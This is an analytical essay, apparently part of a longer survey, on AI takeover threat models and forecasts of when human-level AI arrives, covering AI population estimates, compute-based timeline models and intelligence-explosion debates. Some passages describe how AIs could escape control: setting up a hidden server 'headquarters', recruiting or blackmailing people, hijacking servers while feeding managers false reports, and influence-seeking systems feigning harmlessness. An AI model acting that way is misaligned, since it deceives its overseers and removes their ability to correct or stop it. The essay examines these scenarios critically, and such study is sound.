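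The cost of running a copy is harder to compare, because nobody knows how much computation a language model needs to do one person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that GPT-5 used 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word). It also estimated, in two ways, how many tokens correspond to a human working day.

The number of tokens equivalent to an eight-hour day of human work can be estimated from how fast people think or from how many tokens a model uses on similar work. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On software tasks that take a person an hour, set by the AI evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

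The next table combines these figures. Each copy does one eight-hour day's work on every day of the year.

| Training operations | Operations per token | Tokens per working day | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 100 billion | 240,000 | 148 million |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 600 billion | 240,000 | 25 million |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 100 billion | 8 million | 4.5 million |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 600 billion | 8 million | 740,000 |
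| 5 × 10²⁶ | 600 billion | 8 million | 285,000 |

The estimated size of an AI population depends mainly on the number of tokens per working day, which is how much the AI has to think to do a person's work. Varying this number changes the estimate 33-fold, while operations per token change it sixfold and the two training figures less than threefold. The first human-level AI might reach that level only by thinking at great length about every task, and there would then be far fewer copies than its training budget suggests.

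The table probably gives too many copies, because it combines the compute used to train one model with the compute needed to run another. GPT-5 may well need less compute to run than the model that took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train.

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay found a way to avoid this problem. Training a model takes roughly six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses for each token) for every token it learns from. Running it takes roughly two per active parameter for every token it processes. The number of parameters cancels out, so the computation used for training is enough to produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. If a lab trained a model on 100 trillion tokens, the same computation would produce 300 trillion, enough to run between 100,000 and 3.4 million copies for a year.

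On this view, the number of copies grows only with more training data, not with larger models, which cost more to run as well as to train. The commenter expected the number of copies to rise for a few years and then level off as labs ran short of text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also projects a shortage, in which a leading model in 2028 will use 15 times as much computation as the 2026 one but need 4.5 times as much data as it has.

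The commenter allowed for an exception if developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts at tasks become its training data. Developers have since done this on a large scale, which weakens the case for a levelling off. We can't tell by how much without knowing how labs divide their computation.

A lab can also run copies on all its chips, including those it did not use for the final training run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the chips OpenAI used for running models could support about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers can do only tasks that AI can already do, so the estimate is not a count of human-level AIs. *Counting AGIs* quotes higher estimates for the future, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" once AGI arrives. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected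 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed with 6% of its computing power.

The October 2025 estimate assumed that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in total at the end of 2025, which would support about 25 million digital workers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's total was 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power. The world's AI computing power would therefore have supported roughly 170 million to 250 million digital workers, equal to 3 to 5% of the world's working-age population.

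So in 2025, copies of a human-level AI running on every AI chip in the world would still have been heavily outnumbered by humans. But if the total doubled every nine months, as quarterly chip sales do, it would reach five billion in three to four years, even with no improvement in efficiency. Karnofsky's population is plausible, but matching humanity in size would probably take years of chip production, and humans would have to supply the chips.

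### Whether the population would win

Karnofsky answered the objection that AIs have no bodies by comparing them to a population of skilled people, as large as humanity, living on another planet and trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argued that everyone would be worried, even though those people could not physically attack anyone on Earth. AIs could likewise pay or blackmail people to act for them, and they could operate robots and drones.

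Because people could still switch off the servers, Karnofsky thought the AIs would need a "headquarters" where they could run copies of themselves without interference. Human allies might buy the land and rent the computers so that everything looked legal. Or the AIs might take over a company's servers and send its managers false reports of useful work. Once the AIs had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

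This is plausible for a while, but it depends on nobody noticing a data centre that runs millions of copies, which uses a lot of electricity and needs somebody to deliver the chips. To do without people, the AIs would also need robots that could keep the machines running.

Another objection is that rival AIs would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replied that this would not help if the AIs cooperated against humanity, since only the total strength of each side would matter. But he assumed this cooperation from the start, and it is the most doubtful part of the argument. One commenter pointed out that companies would use AI to watch their own AI, and that anything that helped AIs trust each other could also help people catch them. If AIs plotted by email, for example, an investigator could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan.

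The commenter's point is strong for AIs that belong to different companies and have different goals. It is weaker for millions of copies of one model, which may share goals and be able to predict each other's actions. Even AIs with different goals might form a temporary alliance, as human armies do.

Karnofsky expected some warning signs, such as AIs caught lying or stealing, but he didn't think they would be enough to prevent a takeover. In a revolution, people can go from obeying to fighting quickly once they see that others will join them. Commenters replied that slave revolts have usually failed, and that owners who fear a revolt take precautions. A warning would indeed make people more careful, but companies that earn a lot from AI may respond to each incident with a small repair and carry on.

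Restricting human-level AI to a few computers might not solve the problem either. Karnofsky borrowed the researcher Carl Shulman's comparison of a world full of unused computing power to dry tinder. An AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could then earn money and rent more servers.

Karnofsky argues only that superintelligence isn't necessary. He assumes human-level AI from the start, so his argument can't show that anything less would be enough. One could extend it, though. If AIs can recruit people to do physical work for them, they could also recruit people for the thinking they do badly. A population of AIs that lacked a few human abilities might hire a lawyer or an engineer, though each hire would add someone who could report them.

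### Power that people hand over

Karnofsky's AIs have to win a fight, but other writers have described how people could lose control without one.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano began with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. For example, reducing reported crimes is easier than reducing actual crimes. If a police force uses AI to reduce complaints, the AI may learn to suppress them or to give people a false sense of security. Investors may own more and more on paper while AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they decide how companies use the money.

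At first, people notice such problems and correct them. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to find the problems and design the corrections, and that AI also pursues whatever is easy to measure. Christiano expected any country that stopped using such AI to fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second part of Christiano's story, some AI systems seek influence. Training might not remove them, because such a system has reason to perform well and look harmless until it has enough influence. Eventually people depend so heavily on automation that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. People might also lose control quietly. For example, generals might find that an order is ignored, and that the orders they give in response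 are ignored too.

Christiano also argued that warning signs might not help, because people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into a larger response.

In Christiano's scenario, takeover doesn't require sudden progress or any single superintelligent AI. But the systems do eventually outthink the people and programs that check them, so his argument doesn't show that systems below human level could keep control.

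Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes one overwhelming disaster, with "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries that no longer trust one another go to war.

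Kasirzadeh says her argument holds for narrower AI as well as for AGI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, likewise lists the competence required for a gradual loss of control as "variable". So an accumulative disaster doesn't require human-level AI. But in Kasirzadeh's example, civilisation collapses and no AI controls what remains. The example is evidence that AI below human level could destroy institutions, but not that it could take them over.

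Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that connected economies can recover from a large shock.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that is closer to a takeover. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people, and that this reason would disappear if AI replaced people, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

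People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, that income would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster and cheaper competitors.

The change might be hard to notice. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers might therefore feel richer until shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

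Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets its revenue from AI companies to one that gets it from oil and can ignore its citizens. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might never refuse. Culture could also come to depend less on people. Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that believed in them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves wouldn't need human believers.

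Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would shift the problem to the government instead of solving it. People would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Some writers distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't secure even food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

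This scenario requires machines that are more competitive than people in almost every role in society, which means AI that is at least close to human-level, even if the abilities are spread across many specialised systems. It doesn't require a superintelligence, or AIs that plot together or want power. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore denies that a sudden superintelligence is necessary, but gives only limited support to the view that much weaker AI could take over everything.

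Weaker AI might be enough for part of the process. A state funded by oil doesn't need taxpayers, so it could become independent of most of its citizens by automating its police and army. At first, though, the rulers would gain the power, not the AI. It would become an AI takeover only if the AI later disobeyed the rulers' orders.

### Whether people could take it back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, underestimate resistance. In their scenarios, harms reinforce one another and almost nothing counteracts them. Jedlička points out that people have often organised against new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on AI. AI threatens many highly skilled workers,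 who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, while China's government keeps tight control over companies. People in one region could see what went wrong in another and choose differently.

This is a good reply to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but a less convincing reason to expect that resistance will succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power, and expect governments with advanced AI to predict protests and stop them early. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while factories, offices and armies still need people,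 but the danger is also hardest to see then.

Jedlička's account of "lock-in" gives another reason for caution. A choice can become hard to reverse because everyone has built around it, as happened with the distance between rails in Britain after an Act of Parliament settled the railways' "gauge war" in 1846. A hospital that had run on AI for 20 years might likewise be unable to go back, even if the AI didn't resist, because none of the staff would remember how to do the work. The level of capability an AI needed for a takeover would then depend partly on how much people had forgotten.

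## 2020 to 2025: Models that turn spending into arrival dates

Sotala, Karnofsky and Christiano say little about dates in their takeover arguments. To date one of their scenarios, a forecaster has to estimate when AI will reach the ability that scenario requires. Between 2020 and 2025, several researchers built models that estimate this from spending on AI.

A developer's budget determines how much computation it can buy, so the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three numbers:

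effective compute = budget × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The growth rates multiply too. Effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year if budgets double, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an AI that needs 10,000 times today's effective compute would be about four years and four months away.

The forecaster also has to guess how much effective compute a given ability requires. Later models add a step in which AI automates part of the research, which speeds up all the earlier steps.

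### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used evidence from the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody had built such an AI, so the amount couldn't be measured directly. Ajeya Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky adapted, was working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy at the time. The definition concerns effects rather than abilities, but Cotra was picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, which is close to human-level AI.

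Her six "anchors" are different estimates of how much computation it took to produce a human mind. The typical estimates and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Operations, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for the three networks |
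| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same brain-sized network, with tasks of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | (see above) |
| Long-horizon network | The same network, with tasks of up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | (see above) |
| Evolution | As much as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The highest is ten trillion times the lowest.

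For the three networks, Cotra used a formula:

training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much information as a person processes in a second. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and guessed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many. P is the number of parameters, which Cotra estimated from existing networks at about one for every 30 operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁴. The last term, KP^α, is the number of examples the model needs to learn from. With α at about 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many examples, and a brain-sized model needs roughly 10¹³.

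H is the "horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If one second is enough, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations. Cotra's own calculation, which combines ranges instead of single values, comes out at least ten times higher. If a day is needed, the formula gives 86,400 times as many operations as it does for one second.

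Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model can learn to handle customer service calls from short examples, because each reply either makes sense or doesn't. Learning to master an unfamiliar field might require examples that each last months. Cotra thought short-horizon training alone could automate more than 5% of people's paid work, or make it much more efficient. So even in her model, AI could do a good deal of work in call centres and offices long before it became transformative.

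### When the computation becomes affordable

A training run becomes affordable in the first year in which

budget × computation per dollar ≥ operations needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years.

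The short-horizon anchor, for example, requires 10³² operations with 2020 methods. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, which implies 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, so a billion dollars would then buy 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms had become four times as efficient by then, this would equal 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. The anchor requires 62,500 times more. On Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the training run becomes affordable after 12 years, in 2037.

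Combining all the anchors, Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Developers who can afford the computation might still lack suitable training data, or governments might stop them. Cotra thought these delays would roughly cancel out against cheaper routes that her model ignored. One such route is an AI with uneven abilities, superhuman in some fields and poor in others. Her anchors describe an AI with a human-like balance of abilities, but an uneven one might be cheaper to train and still transform the world. A takeover could therefore become possible before the dates her model gives, even if every number in it is right.

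### Why Cotra brought the date forward

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Cotra's main reason was that she had set the bar too high by assuming AI would need to automate science in general before progress became explosive. Automating AI research might be enough, since the resulting AI could then automate the rest. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist. If they first build AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, the remaining work takes one year. Programming also seems easier to learn from short examples than biology, because most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code. She therefore lowered her estimates of both model size and horizon length.

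She also found that she had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rates in her model, correcting this makes the arrival date only about two and a half years earlier.

Readers found it odd that the new numbers imply a nearly 4% chance per year of transformative AI arriving from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% per year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending was rising quickly because it had started from a low level, and that it could not keep rising at that rate for decades. If AI did not become transformative during the boom, progress would slow along with spending growth. Her forecast therefore makes transformative AI most likely to arrive in the years when budgets grow fastest. Another reader objected that nobody knows when the boom will end, so the probability should fall gradually rather than drop around 2040, and Cotra partly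 agreed.

### How the inputs have fared

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's 2020 assumptions imply 4 × 10²⁶ for 2025, so she was close on physical computation.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post of February 2026, compares the model's other inputs with later data. Cotra was nearly right about how fast spending would grow and prices would fall. She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to rise by about 30% each year. The data suggest about 200%, a threefold improvement, and Epoch AI's more recent best guess was higher still.

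Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't tune their methods to a task that no model can yet do. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because researchers had already found the simplest improvements for the easy task of matching a 2012 program but had many more left to find in the most advanced models.

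The effect on the dates is large. The next table repeats the short-horizon calculation for each anchor, first with Cotra's rate and then with the threefold rate. It omits her limits on improvements in chips and algorithms, so the later dates in particular are too early.

| Anchor | Affordable if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Affordable if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Before 2025 |
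| Short-horizon network | 2037 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long-horizon network | 2054 | 2036 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2041 |

Correcting one number brings the medium-horizon date forward by 12 years and narrows the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon dates from 17 years to seven, although the anchors themselves still differ by a factor of 100,000. When effective compute grows this fast, an error in the growth rate affects the forecast more than an error about the brain does. The lifetime anchor looks too low, since AI had not had an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution by 2025.

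*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts predictions from a forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. The median predictions of the superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, imply a chance of transformative AI of about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050, less than half of Cotra's estimate for each year. They expected algorithms to improve faster than she did, but their other predictions more than offset this.

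Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected someone to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported no such discovery, but argued that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that an elaborate model could depend almost entirely on one or two roughly guessed numbers, and Cotra's model did. It treated the growth rates as fixed, so it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

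Later forecasters have mostly kept Cotra's growth calculation but stopped using the brain to estimate how much effective compute is required. The AI Futures Model, for example, bases this requirement on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Cotra's model assumes that AI has no effect on the speed of progress until it is finished. Her colleague Tom Davidson dropped this assumption in a report that Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate tasks if companies that gave it priority could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone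 who does them.

AI at the starting point would add about $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy. The end point resembles human-level AI, but many specialised systems could reach it together.

Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how fast developers would increase effective compute by that much.

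| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many runs with different assumptions | 3 |

Feedback from automation cuts the time from 12 years to five. In a simplified example of this feedback, AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest. If AI does 20% of the work, people finish the other 80% in 80% of the time, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the very end, as in Grace's example of the search engine that saved its makers a little time. Davidson's model is less strict, because researchers can partly make up for a slow task by doing more of the others. It also includes a second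 feedback, in which useful AI earns money and attracts larger budgets.

The transition took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same assumptions about how much computation the AI would need. Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow full automation in less than a year.

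Davidson thought that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal, but this doesn't establish that a takeover requires such AI. He noted that the model can't be used to predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, so it doesn't show whether an AI could take over at 20% or 60% automation.

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's data, in which effective compute grew about 12-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold. This change alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the estimated training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Together, the two changes moved full automation to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and other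 uncertainties, Crox settled on about 2030.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but about half of the shift comes from the 2.5%, which is a guess. Crox acknowledges that 0.25% or 15% would also be possible and would change the dates substantially. In his aggressive scenario, which starts from 10%, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, which is now close.

Crox expected people to keep doing most of the important research until AI could do more than 80% of it. He then expected one or two years of extremely fast progress. If he is right, slow early progress is a poor guide to how fast later progress will be.

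### When software progress accelerates

Davidson's model includes better chips and bigger budgets. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI software on existing chips, without needing either. Whether this can happen depends largely on the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

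Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more work than the last one did. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the cumulative effort needed by 2^(1/*r*), so

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

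Each doubling takes less time than the one before when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1. The table shows this for a first doubling that takes six months.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 months |
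| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 months |

In the last two rows, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years and about 21 months, respectively, but physical limits would stop the growth before then. If *r* is only slightly above 1, people might not notice the acceleration for a year or two, so crossing 1 doesn't by itself mean a sudden explosion.

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort going into it has grown. Crox used 1.25, which he took from Davidson's model and thought consistent with Epoch AI's research. At that value, if effort grows 2.4-fold a year, software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about 3, each year.

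Even if effort did grow 2.4-fold a year, *r* would still be very uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for yearly growth in software efficiency runs from twofold to 50-fold. With twofold growth, *r* would be 0.8 and progress would slow down, while with tenfold growth, also within the range, *r* would be 2.6 and progress would accelerate sharply.

### The Forethought estimates

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published two studies of this question. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence on *r* and concluded that it will more likely than not exceed 1 when AI fully automates AI research. Historical estimates mainly count the computation that better software saves, but better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, which raises *r*. However, past progress also relied on a growing supply of chips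 for experiments, which a software explosion would not have.

Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the explosion in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They varied three numbers: how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the research (two to 32 times), *r* (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software could improve before reaching its limits (a million-fold to ten quadrillion-fold). They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would fit into one.

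*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates what three years of progress means by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which came out about four years later. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph. GPT-4 could answer questions on almost any subject, and used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute.

The middle values of the first two ranges are an eightfold speed-up and an *r* of 1.2. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles every seven and a half months, and an eightfold speed-up cuts this to just under a month. With an *r* of 1.2, ten doublings would then take about six months. With the same speed-up and an *r* of 0.7, they would take more than four years, and after the seventh doubling progress would be no faster than before AI took over the research. So a burst of progress when AI first automates the research need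 not lead to an explosion.

The 60% and 20% depend on the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose, and they have no case of fully automated research to test those ranges on. The range for *r* reflects this uncertainty, since it includes values at which progress would accelerate and values at which it would not.

### Whether research can outgrow its chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update objected to her new argument on the grounds that a million automated researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results. Two of the surprising advances she had cited, on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, came from fairly simple methods and a great deal of computation.

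Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research progress with equal weights on labour L and computation C is

progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour while the number of chips stays the same.

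| σ | Speed of research with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | No change | No change |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of research, however many researchers are added. Estimates of the elasticity between people and machines in ordinary industries are often below 1. If AI research is similar, a fixed supply of chips would rule out a long intelligence explosion.

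The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages and computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first method gave a σ of about 2.6, which means labour can easily replace computation. Their second method gave a σ of about zero. It assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so a lab with ten times the chips can run no more experiments if its best model is also ten times as large. With data from only four companies, they couldn't determine which estimate was right.

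The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson argued in 2025 that they often can. Automated researchers could think much longer before each experiment, stop failed ones early and write code that wastes less chip time. With better software, an experiment of a given size also needs less computing, so the same chips can run more of them. He also thought that estimates from factories, where nobody has ever increased the workforce a thousandfold, were a poor guide to such an extreme case.

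The Transformer is evidence on the other side, because its advantage over the older design grew with the scale of the test. A lab that tested it only at small scale would have underestimated one of the field's most important inventions. If many discoveries are like this, labs need large experiments to recognise them, and Whitfill and Wu's second method is closer to the truth.

The bottleneck is a stronger objection to a software-only explosion than to fast progress in general. With a σ of 0.7, research could still run up to five times as fast before reaching the ceiling, and at that speed three years of software progress would take about seven months. Chip supply is also growing, and labs could buy more chips with the money that AI earns.

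### Harder ideas and slow training

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. On this view, AI researchers would soon use up the easy discoveries, and the rising difficulty of the rest would offset the increase in their numbers.

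But *r* already accounts for this, since it measures improvement after any increase in difficulty. In the chip industry, the field best known for ideas getting harder to find, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. That suggests an *r* of roughly 5, far above 1. Progress on chips didn't explode, because chips don't do research and the number of researchers grew slowly. Software might be different from chips, and *r* could fall as the best ideas run out. The objection succeeds only if *r* for AI software is below 1 or soon falls below it.

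Developers usually take months to train a new AI system, and an AI researcher can't benefit from a better design until the new system is ready. Crox points out that Davidson's 2023 model omits this delay and therefore probably makes the transition too fast.

Davidson later replied that developers could use some of each improvement to shorten training. If software becomes four times as efficient, a lab can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, or one with twice as much effective compute in half the time. Labs can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools or further training. But any part of an efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model, so retraining would still slow an explosion. This could matter a lot if *r* is barely above 1. Retraining also makes an explosion lasting only days or weeks much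 less plausible than one that takes a year.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also doubts that AI would seek power by default, made a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that the kind of intelligence explosion Good imagined will happen. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that Good, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers did not provide it.

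Thorstad argues that growth usually slows because ideas get harder to find, because one step that can't be sped up holds back all the others, and because resources run out and physical limits are reached. Bostrom's fast scenarios assume that AI does not get much harder to improve as it becomes more intelligent. Thorstad sees little reason to believe this, since progress in most fields of research has become harder as the field advanced.

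Thorstad also questions whether growth in computing power means growth in intelligence. Computers became exponentially faster for decades, while chess programs' ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts rose closer to linearly. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities shows the same pattern.

This is a good reason not to read "a thousand times as efficient" as "a thousand times as intelligent", but it doesn't rule out acceleration. If each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to a model's score, the score rises steadily when doublings take equal time. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the score rises faster and faster, though much less sharply than efficiency does.

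Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is persuasive against anyone who is confident of an explosion. Davidson and Houlden are not confident of one, since they estimate about a 40% chance that AI will not compress even three years of progress into one. Their estimates also include limits on how far software can improve, so they forecast a burst of progress that ends, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks.

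Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion is also less reassuring if takeover doesn't require superintelligence. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs win by numbers, so they could take over even if their abilities levelled off at human level. The timing would then depend on when human-level AI and the chips to run it arrive, and Thorstad's objections give little reason to expect either later.

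## 2025 to August 2026: Forecasts from measured coding ability

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much computation it would take to build an AI that could do a researcher's work. By 2025, AI systems were writing enough useful software for forecasters to measure their progress and extend the trend. Coding was a natural choice because labs already used AI to write code for AI research, so progress in coding might speed up the rest of that research.

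Most of these forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure that the AI evaluation group METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

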